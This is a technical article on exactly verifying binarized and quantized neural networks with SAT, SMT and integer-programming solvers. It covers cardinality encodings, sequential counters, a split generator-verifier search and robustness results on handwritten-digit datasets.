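# SAT-based verification of binarized and quantized neural networks

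## Binarized networks, quantized networks and the tools of exact verification

SAT-based verification uses logic solvers to prove or refute statements about a trained neural network, for instance that no small change to a given photograph changes the label the network assigns it. SAT stands for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The approach suits networks that compute with very few bits. In a binarized neural network (BNN), the activations, and usually the weights, take only two values, such as −1 and +1. A quantized neural network (QNN) computes with low-bit integers, typically 4 to 10 bits wide, and rounds and clamps the result after each layer. Each step is a finite operation on bits, so a formula can describe the whole network exactly, and a solver can use that formula to search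 for an input on which the network fails.

Engineers developed low-bit networks to save energy and memory, while computer scientists separately developed SAT solvers for tasks such as checking circuits and software. Researchers brought the two together in 2017, when they first translated a deep network exactly into a Boolean formula.

### Feedforward networks and the cost of running them

A feedforward network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron after the input layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function. With the capped rectifier that is common in quantized networks, neuron $i$ computes

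$$x_i = \min\Big(\max\Big(b_i + \sum_j w_{ij}x_j,\ 0\Big),\ N\Big).$$

A classifier has one output neuron per class and predicts the class whose output is largest. Training adjusts the weights $w_{ij}$ and biases $b_i$, usually in 32-bit floating point. Verification starts after training, when the weights and biases are fixed.

Most of the energy of running a network goes into multiplying, adding and moving numbers. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) reports that moving from 32 bits to 8 reduces memory by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. According to figures for an older generation of chips, reprinted in *Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016), an 8-bit integer multiplication uses 0.2 picojoules, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication 3.7, and a 64-bit read from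 main memory 1,300 to 2,600. Shrinking the weights therefore matters at least as much as reducing the energy used for arithmetic. Low-bit networks are also common in industry. Tesla, for example, designed the third generation of its Autopilot hardware to run 8-bit networks.

### A binarized block

Courbariaux and colleagues took the saving to its limit by training networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1 at run time. The product of two such numbers is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. A chip can therefore replace multiplication with XNOR, the logic gate that outputs 1 when its two inputs match, and count the matches. With $m$ matches among $n$ inputs, the weighted sum is $2m-n$. The weights need 1/32 of the memory of 32-bit weights. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the best of these networks had an error rate of 0.96%, against 0.94% for the full-precision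 network in the same comparison. The gap was larger on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where the error rates were 10.15% and 7.62%.

Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, describe a BNN as a chain of blocks. An internal block turns one vector of ±1 values into another in three steps:

1. A linear map, $y = Ax + b$, where the entries of $A$ are ±1 and those of $b$ are real numbers.
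2. Batch normalization, $z_i = \alpha_i (y_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i + \gamma_i$, which recentres and rescales each value. The constants come from training, and $\sigma_i$ is positive.
3. The sign function, which outputs +1 if $z_i \ge 0$ and −1 otherwise.

The output block applies one more linear map and returns the position of the largest entry. Inputs such as pixels are usually 8-bit integers rather than ±1 values, so the first layer processes them bit by bit and adds the results with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on.

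Narodytska and colleagues give a small example with two inputs and one output: $A = [1, -1]$, $b = -0.5$, $\alpha = 0.12$, $\mu = -0.1$, $\sigma = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. Working it through for all four possible inputs gives:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y$ | $z$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −0.5 | 0.076 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.196 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −2.5 | −0.044 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.076 | +1 |

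If we read +1 as true, the neuron computes "$x_1$ or not $x_2$". Its six numerical constants reduce to a Boolean function of two variables, so the neuron can be translated exactly into logical clauses.

### A quantized layer

Integer networks with more than one bit use fixed-point numbers. A fixed-point number is an integer with an agreed scale. With $F$ fractional bits, the integer $a$ stands for $2^{-F}a$, so if $F = 2$, the integer 5 stands for 1.25. Fixed-point values are evenly spaced, whereas a floating-point number carries its own exponent, so its precision varies with its size. Multiplying two numbers with $F$ fractional bits gives a product with $2F$, which the device has to shift right to restore the original scale.

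Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, write one neuron of such a layer as

$$x'_i=\sum_j w_{ij}x_j+b_i,\qquad x''_i=\lfloor 2^{-k_i}x'_i\rfloor,\qquad y_i=\max\big(0,\min(2^{N_i}-1,\ x''_i)\big).$$

All quantities are integers. The middle step shifts the sum right by $k_i$ bits and throws away the remainder, and the last step clamps the result to the range that $N_i$ bits can hold.

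With $F=2$ fractional bits, the weights 0.75 and −0.5 become the integers 3 and −2, and the inputs 1.25 and 0.5 become 5 and 2. The integer sum is $3\cdot5-2\cdot2=11$, in units of 1/16. Adding a bias of 5/16, stored as 5, gives 16. A right shift by two bits then gives 4, which represents 1.0, the same value as in exact arithmetic. A 4-bit clamp leaves 4 unchanged, but it would turn 20 into 15 and −3 into 0.

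*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner) uses a slightly different rule, which adds the bias after the shift. The bias must then be a whole number of quarters, so 5/16 rounds to 1/4. The same neuron now yields $\lfloor 11/4\rfloor + 1 = 3$ quarters, or 0.75. Each rule exactly describes a different device.

Deployed software uses more elaborate arithmetic. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) describes the scheme built into TensorFlow Lite, Google's library for running networks on phones. An 8-bit integer $q$ represents the real number $S(q-Z)$, where the scale $S$ can be any positive number and the zero-point $Z$ is the integer that represents 0. The device adds the products of 8-bit numbers and a 32-bit bias in a 32-bit accumulator. It then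 multiplies the total by a constant between 0 and 1, using an integer multiplication followed by a shift that rounds to nearest, and clamps the result to the range 0 to 255. If every scale is a power of two, only the shift is needed, and the computation matches the simpler formula of Henzinger and colleagues except for the zero-points and the rounding mode.

### Two ways to obtain a low-bit network

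Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a network already trained in floating point, using little or no further data. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so the weights can adapt. Nagel and colleagues find post-training quantization sufficient in most cases at 8 bits, and recommend quantization-aware training for lower bit widths. The weakness of post-training quantization is that weights in a layer share a scale. Jacob and colleagues saw weight ranges within one layer differ by a factor of more than 100, and a grid coarse enough to cover the widest range leaves little resolution for the narrow ones. They also found that small models lost much more accuracy from post-training quantization than large ones.

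The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent would stall if it used the true gradient of a rounding step. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, treats rounding as the identity when computing gradients. BNN training does the same with the sign function. The training procedure keeps full-precision copies of the weights throughout and rounds them only when evaluating the network.

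Quantization-aware training normally runs in floating point and only simulates the device's integer arithmetic. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*, warn that a device's accumulator may overflow even when the simulation is accurate. Some hardware projects try to remove the mismatch during training. The design flow in *Design Environment of Quantization-Aware Edge AI Hardware for Few-Shot Learning* (2026) uses fixed-point processing both in pre-training and on the chip, whereas the conventional flow pre-trains in floating point.

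### The verification question

A specification for a network $f$ has two parts: a condition $\varphi$ on inputs and a condition $\psi$ on outputs. The network meets the specification if every input satisfying $\varphi$ produces an output satisfying $\psi$. Solvers search for the opposite, an assignment that makes

$$\varphi(x)\ \wedge\ y=f(x)\ \wedge\ \neg\psi(y)$$

true. Any such assignment is a counterexample, a concrete input on which the network breaks its specification. If no assignment exists, the specification holds for every input it covers.

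The property that dominates the literature is local robustness: no input within a given distance of a chosen input changes the predicted class. It matters because of adversarial attacks, small deliberate changes that make a network misclassify, such as marks on a stop sign that lead a driving system to read it as a speed limit. Suppose the network assigns class $c$ to an image $x^0$. In the maximum norm, distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so every pixel may move by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others. The search formula becomes

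$$\max_i |x_i-x^0_i|\le\varepsilon\ \wedge\ y=f(x)\ \wedge\ \bigvee_{j\ne c} y_j\ge y_c,$$

where a tie counts as a failure. Testing cannot settle this even for small images. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and if each may move up or down by one grey level or stay put, there are up to $3^{784}$ images to try, roughly $10^{374}$.

Narodytska and colleagues use the same template to check whether two networks ever give different outputs for the same input. Giacobbe and colleagues use it to find how much a grade predictor's output can differ between two students who are identical except for gender.

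### SAT solvers and conflict-driven search

SAT solvers usually take formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins literals with "or", and a CNF formula joins clauses with "and". An example that Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik (2008), in *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers*, work through shows how the search goes. With the variables renamed, the formula is

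$$(q\vee r\vee\neg s)\wedge(r\vee\neg t)\wedge(s\vee t\vee u)\wedge(\neg u\vee\neg v)\wedge(p\vee\neg u\vee\neg w)\wedge(v\vee w).$$

The solver first decides, meaning it guesses a value for a variable. Say it sets $p$, then $q$, then $r$ to false. After each decision it propagates, which means that if all but one of a clause's literals are false, it makes the remaining literal true. Here $s$ and $t$ must be false, so $u$ must be true, which forces $v$ and $w$ to be false. But the last clause requires $v$ or $w$ to be true, so the solver has reached a conflict.

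A conflict-driven solver now works out why the conflict arose, whereas a plain backtracking search would just flip the latest guess. Combining $(v\vee w)$ with $(\neg u\vee\neg v)$ gives $(w\vee\neg u)$, and combining that with $(p\vee\neg u\vee\neg w)$ gives $(p\vee\neg u)$. The solver adds this learned clause to the formula and jumps back to the decision on $p$, dropping its guesses for $q$ and $r$. The learned clause immediately forces $u$ to be false, and it rules out every later assignment in which $p$ is false and $u$ is true. The loop ends when every variable has a value and no clause fails, or when a conflict arises that depends on no guesses, in which case the formula is unsatisfiable.

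SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete, so an algorithm that is fast on every formula is very unlikely to exist. In practice, solvers do far better than this suggests. Marques-Silva and Malik (2018), in *Propositional SAT Solving*, trace this improvement to the mid-1990s, when the solvers GRASP and relsat introduced clause learning. Later solvers could often handle industrial formulas with tens of thousands or even millions of variables. Those formulas came from circuits and software, and the results may not carry over to formulas from neural networks, which contain long sums over hundreds of inputs.

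### SMT and integer programming

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) lets formulas contain statements from a background theory, such as $a \ge 3$ for an integer $a$. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an eager approach, which translates everything into SAT at the start, from a lazy one, which couples a SAT solver to a specialist solver for the theory. An introductory article in *Communications of the ACM* with the same main title illustrates the lazy approach with the formula $\neg(a\ge3)\wedge(a\ge3\vee a\ge5)$. The SAT solver treats the two comparisons as unrelated Boolean variables and sets $a\ge3$ to false and $a\ge5$ to true. The arithmetic solver rejects this assignment and returns the clause $(a\ge3)\vee\neg(a\ge5)$, after which the SAT solver finds the formula unsatisfiable.

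The relevant theory for quantized networks is usually the theory of bit-vectors, which are fixed-width integers that behave as they do in a processor. In 32-bit signed arithmetic, $2^{30}+2^{30}$ overflows to $-2^{31}$, and a bit-vector solver reproduces that result, while a solver for mathematical integers would not. The eager approach to bit-vectors, called bit-blasting, replaces each addition or multiplication with the Boolean circuit that performs it.

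Integer linear programming (ILP) maximizes or minimizes a linear expression under linear constraints, with integer values for all variables. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) allows some variables to be real. The linear map and batch normalization of a BNN block are already linear equations. The sign function is a condition on its input $z$, and the standard encoding uses a 0–1 variable $\delta$ and a constant $M$ larger than any value $|z|$ can reach: $z\ge -M(1-\delta)$ and $z<M\delta$. Setting $\delta=1$ forces $z\ge0$, setting $\delta=0$ forces $z<0$, and the neuron's output is $2\delta-1$. Solvers do not accept strict inequalities, so in practice the second constraint uses $\le$ with a small margin. A typical solver first ignores the integer restriction, solves the easier linear problem, and then branches on variables that should be integers but have fractional values.

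### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question with a proof or a counterexample. Conflict-driven SAT solving has both properties. Each learned clause follows from the existing clauses, so adding it never removes a solution, and the search cannot end until it has found a solution or shown that none exists.

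Faster methods leave some questions undecided. Some verifiers, which are sound but incomplete, compute an outer bound on the outputs a network can produce. If everything within the bound is safe, so is the network, but an unsafe bound may only mean that the bound is too loose. Attacks by gradient descent often find counterexamples quickly, but failing to find one doesn't prove the network safe. Complete methods take longer, and a solver that reaches its time limit gives no answer, so the share of questions it settles matters as much as the share it answers favourably.

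### One set of weights, several functions

Soundness also covers only the function that the formula describes. Henzinger and colleagues distinguish a network from its interpretation, the arithmetic used to evaluate it. The same trained network is a different function under each of three interpretations. The real-valued idealization $[\![f]\!]_{\mathbb R}$ never rounds. The floating-point interpretation $[\![f]\!]_{\text{float32}}$ rounds after each operation, so the order of a sum matters. For example, evaluating $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ from left to right in 32-bit floating point gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. The fixed-point interpretation $[\![f]\!]_{\text{int-}k}$ rounds to a coarse, evenly spaced grid and clamps values outside its range.

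Most verifiers for ordinary networks treat the network as computing with real numbers, because rectifier networks are then piecewise linear and linear programming applies. Their users assume that floating-point rounding is too small to matter. That assumption is hard to defend with 8-bit numbers, and Giacobbe and colleagues found networks that were robust in real arithmetic but not after quantization. A claim that a network is robust around an image must therefore specify the arithmetic, including the word widths, the rounding rule, where the bias is added and what happens on overflow.

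Binarized networks largely avoid this difficulty. A weighted sum of ±1 values is a whole number, which any arithmetic with enough bits computes exactly. Inside the network, rounding can therefore matter only when the sum is compared with a neuron's threshold. In the example of Narodytska and colleagues, the neuron outputs +1 when $x_1-x_2$ is at least about −1.27. Since $x_1-x_2$ can only be −2, 0 or 2, any threshold above −2 and up to 0 gives the same outputs.

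## The first exact translation of a binarized network into a Boolean formula, 2017 to 2018

In September 2017 Narodytska and colleagues posted the first exact Boolean encoding of a deep neural network. About three weeks later a group at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, posted another that it had worked out independently.

The bias and batch-normalization constants inside each block are real numbers, so encoding the block's steps one at a time would bring real arithmetic into the formula. According to Narodytska (2018), in *Formal Analysis of Deep Binarized Neural Networks*, the key insight is to consider the composition of the steps instead. The composed function maps bits to bits, so the real constants inside it can be rounded safely.

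### Folding a block into one integer threshold

The derivation starts from a mixed-integer program. For a neuron with weights $a$, bias $b$ and batch-normalization constants $\alpha, \mu, \sigma, \gamma$, the constraints are

$$y=\langle a,x\rangle+b,\qquad \sigma z=\alpha y-\alpha\mu+\sigma\gamma,\qquad z\ge0\Rightarrow v=1,\qquad z<0\Rightarrow v=-1,$$

where $\langle a,x\rangle$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j a_jx_j$ and $v$ is the neuron's output. A large constant $M$ turns the implications into linear constraints, as described earlier. This works, but every neuron brings two real variables, $y$ and $z$, whose only job is to carry a value from $x$ to $v$.

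Substituting them away leaves one condition for $v=1$:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sigma}\big(\langle a,x\rangle+b-\mu\big)+\gamma\ \ge\ 0 .$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, this is the same as

$$\langle a,x\rangle\ \ge\ T,\qquad T=\mu-b-\frac{\sigma\gamma}{\alpha}.$$

The left side is a sum of ±1 values, so it is a whole number, and rounding $T$ up to $C=\lceil T\rceil$ does not change which inputs satisfy the condition. One integer per neuron now replaces all the real constants of the block, so the program is purely integer. For the two-input neuron in the paper's running example, $T$ is about −1.27 and $C$ is −1.

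Training can leave $\alpha$ negative. Dividing by a negative number flips the inequality, so the neuron then outputs +1 when the weighted sum is at *most* $T$, and $T$ has to be rounded down. Narodytska and colleagues mention the rounding but keep "at least" for negative $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ in the two-input example changes from 0.12 to −0.12, $T$ becomes about 2.07. The weighted sum $x_1-x_2$ never exceeds 2, so the neuron outputs +1 on all four inputs, but the printed rule gives $x_1-x_2\ge2$, which holds on only one of them. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, state the correct rule, in which both the rounding and the comparison depend on the sign of $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is zero, the input has no influence and the sign of $\gamma$ determines the output.

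### A neuron as a count of true literals

A SAT solver works with true and false rather than +1 and −1. Let the Boolean variable $x_j^{b}$ be true when $x_j=+1$, and define a literal for each input:

$$l_j=\begin{cases}x_j^{b} & \text{if } a_j=+1\\ \neg x_j^{b} & \text{if } a_j=-1.\end{cases}$$

The literal $l_j$ is true exactly when the input agrees with its weight, so $a_jx_j=2l_j-1$ if we count true as 1 and false as 0. Summing over $n$ inputs turns the threshold condition into

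$$\sum_{j=1}^n l_j\ \ge\ D,\qquad D=\Big\lceil\frac{C+n}{2}\Big\rceil .$$

This is a cardinality constraint: at least $D$ of $n$ literals are true. The constraint doesn't have to hold, though. It holds on some inputs and fails on others, and the neuron's output records which. The full description of the neuron is therefore

$$v^{b}\ \Leftrightarrow\ \sum_{j=1}^n l_j\ge D,$$

which is a reified cardinality constraint. "Reified" means that a Boolean variable, here the output $v^{b}$, stands for the truth of the constraint.

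Take a neuron with five inputs and weights (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1). Let the bias be −0.5, $\mu=-0.1$ and $\gamma=0$, so that the neuron outputs +1 when

$$x_1-x_2+x_3+x_4-x_5\ \ge\ 0.4 .$$

A sum of five ±1 values is always odd, so the smallest sum that passes is 1. Rounding 0.4 up gives $C=1$, and $D=\lceil(1+5)/2\rceil=3$. The neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least 3 of the 5 literals

$$x_1^{b},\quad \neg x_2^{b},\quad x_3^{b},\quad x_4^{b},\quad \neg x_5^{b}$$

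are true. Any threshold above −1 and up to 1 gives the same neuron, so a small change to the bias or the batch-normalization constants often leaves the formula untouched.

The derivation also covers convolutional layers, since a convolution is linear too. Each output position has its own constraint over the input patch it depends on.

When $\alpha$ is negative, the neuron needs an "at most" constraint. The encoding for "at least" constraints also handles this case, because at most $D$ of $n$ literals are true exactly when at least $n-D$ of their negations are true.

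### Sequential counters

For five inputs, we could write the clauses directly. If $v^{b}$ is true, every group of three literals must contain a true one, and if it is false, every group of three must contain a false one. There are 10 such groups, so 20 clauses of four literals each describe the neuron with no extra variables. But the number of clauses grows so quickly that a neuron with 200 inputs and a threshold of 100 would need about $1.8\times10^{59}$.

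Narodytska and colleagues instead use the sequential counter, an encoding that Sinz, in *Towards an Optimal CNF Encoding of Boolean Cardinality Constraints*, published in 2005. It goes through the literals in order and keeps a running total. The auxiliary variable $r_{i,j}$ is true when at least $j$ of the first $i$ literals are true. For the first literal,

$$r_{1,1}\Leftrightarrow l_1,\qquad \neg r_{1,j}\ \text{ for } j\ge2,$$

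and for each later one,

$$r_{i,1}\Leftrightarrow r_{i-1,1}\vee l_i,\qquad r_{i,j}\Leftrightarrow r_{i-1,j}\vee(r_{i-1,j-1}\wedge l_i)\ \text{ for } j\ge2 .$$

The last rule covers the two ways to have $j$ true literals among the first $i$: either there were already $j$ before literal $i$, or there were $j-1$ and literal $i$ is true.

Suppose the five-input neuron receives (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1). The weighted sum is 1, so the output should be +1. The counter fills in as follows.

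| $i$ | Literal | Value | $r_{i,1}$ | $r_{i,2}$ | $r_{i,3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1^{b}$ | true | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | $\neg x_2^{b}$ | false | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | $x_3^{b}$ | false | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | $x_4^{b}$ | true | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | $\neg x_5^{b}$ | true | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom right entry, $r_{5,3}$, is the answer, and the output variable copies it: $v^{b}\Leftrightarrow r_{5,3}$.

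In clause form, the first row needs four clauses:

$$(\neg l_1\vee r_{1,1}),\quad(l_1\vee\neg r_{1,1}),\quad(\neg r_{1,2}),\quad(\neg r_{1,3}).$$

Each of the rows $i=2,\dots,5$ needs three clauses for its first column,

$$(\neg l_i\vee r_{i,1}),\quad(\neg r_{i-1,1}\vee r_{i,1}),\quad(\neg r_{i,1}\vee l_i\vee r_{i-1,1}),$$

and four for each of the columns $j=2,3$:

$$(\neg r_{i-1,j}\vee r_{i,j}),\quad(\neg l_i\vee\neg r_{i-1,j-1}\vee r_{i,j}),$$
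$$(\neg r_{i,j}\vee r_{i-1,j}\vee l_i),\quad(\neg r_{i,j}\vee r_{i-1,j}\vee r_{i-1,j-1}).$$

The first row takes 4 clauses, the other rows take 4 × 11 = 44, and 2 more tie $r_{5,3}$ to the output, for a total of 50. The 21 variables are 5 inputs, 15 counter variables and 1 output. In general, a neuron needs $nD$ counter variables and $(n-1)(4D-1)+D+3$ clauses. The neuron with 200 inputs and a threshold of 100 needs 20,000 counter variables and 79,504 clauses, which is a lot for one neuron but feasible.

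Sinz's original counter is smaller because it enforces a constraint that must hold, so it needs only one direction of each equivalence. Enforcing "at most 2 of 5 are false" takes 18 clauses and 8 auxiliary variables. A neuron's encoding needs both directions because its output can be true or false, and the next layer depends on which.

The first version of the paper by Narodytska and colleagues mistakenly gave the one-way clauses together with Sinz's overflow clauses, which forbid more than $D$ true literals. For the five-input neuron, those clauses would rule out every input with four or five matches. A solver could then report a network as robust because the formula had excluded the inputs that break it. A later version replaced these clauses with the equivalences above. The results table is the same in both versions, so the mistake was probably in the text, not the code.

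Sinz also describes a counter built from binary adders that needs only about $7n$ clauses, whatever the threshold. The sequential counter is larger, but it can make up for its size because propagation alone does the counting. If the five-input neuron must output +1 and the first two literals are false, the solver deduces without guessing that the other three are true. With the adder version, it may have to search. Wynn (2018), in *A comparison of encodings for cardinality constraints in a SAT solver*, found the sequential counter the fastest of three clause encodings on a range of combinatorial problems, though earlier comparisons had disagreed about which encoding was best. From 2020, researchers also built solvers that handle the constraint directly instead of encoding the counting as clauses.

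### The output layer

The last block computes a score $w_i=\langle a_i,x\rangle+b_i$ for each class and returns the class with the highest score. For each pair of classes, Narodytska and colleagues introduce a Boolean variable $d_{ij}$ that is true when $w_i\ge w_j$. The block returns class $i$ if $d_{ij}$ is true for every $j$.

Each comparison is again a reified cardinality constraint. Where two classes have the same weight on an input, that input adds the same amount to both scores and cancels. Only the $m$ inputs on which the weights differ remain, and each of them shifts the difference of the scores by +2 or −2. If $L$ of these $m$ inputs favour class $i$, then $w_i\ge w_j$ becomes

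$$L\ \ge\ \Big\lceil \frac m2+\frac{b_j-b_i}{4}\Big\rceil .$$

The paper's example has two inputs and two classes, with $w_1=x_1-x_2-0.5$ and $w_2=-x_1+x_2+0.2$. Both inputs have different coefficients in the two classes, so $m=2$ and the threshold is $\lceil1+0.175\rceil=2$. Class 1 scores higher only when $x_1=+1$ and $x_2=-1$.

A robustness query only has to check whether any other class reaches the correct class's score. With ten classes, this takes nine comparisons and one clause joining them, instead of the 90 comparisons used for a full ranking.

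The paper assumes for simplicity that scores never tie. On a real device they can, particularly if the biases are whole numbers, and an exact encoding then has to follow the device's tie-breaking rule. If the lower-numbered class wins ties, the encoding requires the winning class to score at least as high as every higher-numbered class and strictly higher than every lower-numbered one.

### Integer pixels

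The cardinality trick is hard to apply to 8-bit pixels. If the first layer takes each pixel as eight separate bits, with weights from 1 to 128, the sum is no longer a plain count. Repeating each bit as many times as its weight would make it a count again, but the constraint for a neuron with 784 input pixels would then contain almost 200,000 literals.

In their general encoding, Narodytska and colleagues treat each pixel's perturbation $\tau_i$ as an integer variable between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. A standard conversion turns the integer constraints into clauses, and further constraints keep $x_i+\tau_i$ within the valid range of pixel values. In their experiments, they simplified this by putting an extra batch-normalization and sign step in front of the network, which reduces every pixel to a single bit before the first linear layer. This lowered accuracy by less than one percentage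 point.

It also makes the search space much smaller than it would be if every pixel's bit could change. Suppose a pixel becomes +1 when its value reaches 100. With $\varepsilon=3$, only pixels with values from 97 to 102 can change their bit. Every other pixel's bit is constant, so the encoder can simplify the counters.

Jia and Rinard later found a way to keep more than one bit per pixel. If a pixel can range from $p$ to $q$, they write its value as $p+t_1+\dots+t_{q-p}$, where each $t_i$ is a Boolean variable. For example, a pixel between 119 and 121 is $119+t_1+t_2$. The clause $t_1\vee\neg t_2$ allows $t_2$ to be true only if $t_1$ is, so each value has only one representation. Since the pixel is a constant plus a count of true variables, the first layer is an ordinary cardinality constraint. The number of variables grows with $\varepsilon$, and Jia and Rinard reduce it by rounding pixels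 to a coarser grid.

### Robustness, equivalence and inversion as formulas

The robustness formula follows the earlier template and adds a condition that keeps every pixel within its valid range. In any satisfying assignment, the values of $\tau$ are an adversarial perturbation.

To test whether two networks are equivalent, Narodytska and colleagues encode both with the same input variables but separate internal variables, and require different labels:

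$$\bigwedge_i \big(\text{LB}\le x_i\le \text{UB}\big)\ \wedge\ \text{BNN}_1(x,o_1)\ \wedge\ \text{BNN}_2(x,o_2)\ \wedge\ o_1\ne o_2 .$$

LB and UB are the lowest and highest valid pixel values. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the networks agree on every valid image. Otherwise, the solution is an image on which they disagree. This method can check a compressed network against the original. It can also check whether the order of two preprocessing steps, such as blurring and rotating, ever affects the output, by comparing two copies of the same BNN with the steps applied in opposite orders.

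The paper gives no measurements for equivalence, which is probably harder to check than local robustness. The formula ranges over all images instead of a small neighbourhood of one, so no pixel becomes a constant. Equivalence is also a very strict requirement, because a compressed network that is just as good on real photographs could easily differ from the original on some image of random noise.

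The same encoding covers universal perturbations, which are single changes that each cause errors on a large share of a set of images. The formula contains one copy of the network per image, all sharing the same perturbation $\tau$, and one more cardinality constraint to count the errors. The formula therefore grows with the number of images.

Narodytska's 2018 overview adds inversion, where the solver looks for an input that produces a given output. In joint work with Korneev and others, she used a BNN that predicts how a fluid spreads through a porous material from a black-and-white image of the material's structure. Inverting the network yields a new structure with chosen properties. The group used integer-programming and SMT solvers to generate such images at 16 by 16 pixels with a three-layer network.

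### Splitting the network in two

The formulas are large, so Narodytska and colleagues tried to make the search easier by splitting the network after its first block. One formula, the generator, describes the allowed perturbations and the first block. The other, the verifier, describes the remaining blocks and the wrong label. The two formulas share only the variables $y$, which are the 200 activations that pass from the first block of their network to the second.

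The search is a loop:

1. Solve the generator alone. This gives a perturbation and the activations $\hat y$ that it causes.
2. Check whether the verifier formula is satisfiable with $y=\hat y$. If it is, the perturbation is a counterexample and the search ends.
3. If not, extract an unsatisfiable core from the solver, meaning a subset of the values in $\hat y$ that already makes a wrong label impossible.
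4. Add a clause to the generator that forbids this subset, and go back to step 1.

If the generator becomes unsatisfiable, no perturbation works and the network is robust on the image.

Step 2 alone only runs the rest of the network, since fixing $y$ fixes everything after it. The core makes the loop worthwhile. Suppose three activations, $y_3=+1$, $y_{17}=-1$ and $y_{40}=+1$, are enough to guarantee the correct label. The new clause then removes every activation pattern containing those three values, which is one eighth of all $2^{200}$ patterns. If the core contains nearly all 200 values, the clause removes almost nothing. The loop always ends because there are finitely many patterns, but how soon depends on the size of the cores.

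The paper presents the core as a simple case of a Craig interpolant. If two formulas $A$ and $B$ contradict each other, an interpolant is a formula that follows from $A$, contradicts $B$, and uses only variables that appear in both. The general method, counterexample-guided search, came from hardware and software verification.

### Results on handwritten digits

Narodytska and colleagues tested robustness on MNIST and two harder variants, one with digits rotated by a random angle and one with patches of photographs behind the digits. The network had about 198,000 weights in four internal blocks and an output block, with 200 neurons in the first internal block and 100 in each of the other three. Its accuracy was 95.7% on MNIST, 71% on the rotated digits and 70% on the digits with backgrounds.

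The experiments used 200 correctly classified test images from each dataset, 20 per digit, and allowed every pixel to change by up to 1, 3 or 5 grey levels. Each query had a 300-second limit. To find attacks sooner, each search started with the half of the pixels that most influenced the output and moved to all pixels only if that failed. The experiments compared three methods: the plain SAT encoding and the SAT encoding with the split network, both solved with Glucose, and the integer program, solved with SCIP.

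Images settled out of 200, either by a proof or by a counterexample:

| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | SAT | SAT, split network | ILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 180 | 171 | 130 |
| MNIST | 3 | 187 | 181 | 148 |
| MNIST | 5 | 191 | 188 | 165 |
| Rotated digits | 1 | 179 | 197 | 125 |
| Rotated digits | 3 | 193 | 198 | 155 |
| Rotated digits | 5 | 196 | 198 | 170 |
| Photo backgrounds | 1 | 191 | 191 | 143 |
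| Photo backgrounds | 3 | 107 | 119 | 67 |
| Photo backgrounds | 5 | 104 | 116 | 70 |

Plain SAT solved between 52% and 98% of the images, and ILP between 34% and 85%. SAT solved more in all nine rows. Splitting the network increased the number solved on the rotated digits and on the larger perturbations with photo backgrounds, but reduced it slightly on plain MNIST. It also reduced the average time on plain MNIST, from about 77 seconds to 34 for $\varepsilon=1$. Each method's average covers only the images it solved, so ILP's low averages (about 32 seconds in the same row) don't show that it was faster.

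This comparison is good evidence for the encoding, but it doesn't settle whether SAT or integer programming suits BNNs better. It involves one solver of each kind and a basic integer formulation, and researchers developed stronger formulations from 2019 onwards.

A high share of settled images also doesn't show that a network is robust, because an image counts as settled when an attack is found. The paper reports proofs of robustness separately only for the images with photo backgrounds. At $\varepsilon=1$, SAT proved 138 of the 200 robust and found attacks on 53. At $\varepsilon=3$, the split search proved 21 robust and found attacks on 98, leaving 81 undecided. At $\varepsilon=5$, it proved only 4 robust. Since the network classifies about 70% of such images correctly, its verifiable accuracy was roughly 48% for a change of one grey level, which is too small to see. Jia and Rinard later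 tested MNIST networks with changes of up to 0.3 of the full pixel range, or about 76 grey levels.

The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had about 3 million variables and 12 million clauses. If all 784 pixels could flip and thresholds sat near the middle, the counters of the first layer alone would need roughly 61 million variables. Most pixels must therefore have been constants, which suggests that the small perturbations kept the formulas much smaller. Formula size is still the standard complaint about this approach. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* that a few hundred neurons can easily produce millions of variables and clauses.

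Besides size, reification is also an obstacle, according to Narodytska's later talk *Logic-based verification and explanation of NNs*. If "at least 3 of 5" has to hold, two false literals force the other three to be true, but they force nothing when the constraint defines a neuron whose output is still unknown. In a deep network, the solver mostly faces neurons with unknown outputs, so it has to guess far more often. The talk put the practical limit for robustness queries at under 200,000 parameters, and then only for very small $\varepsilon$.

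### Sharing counts between neurons

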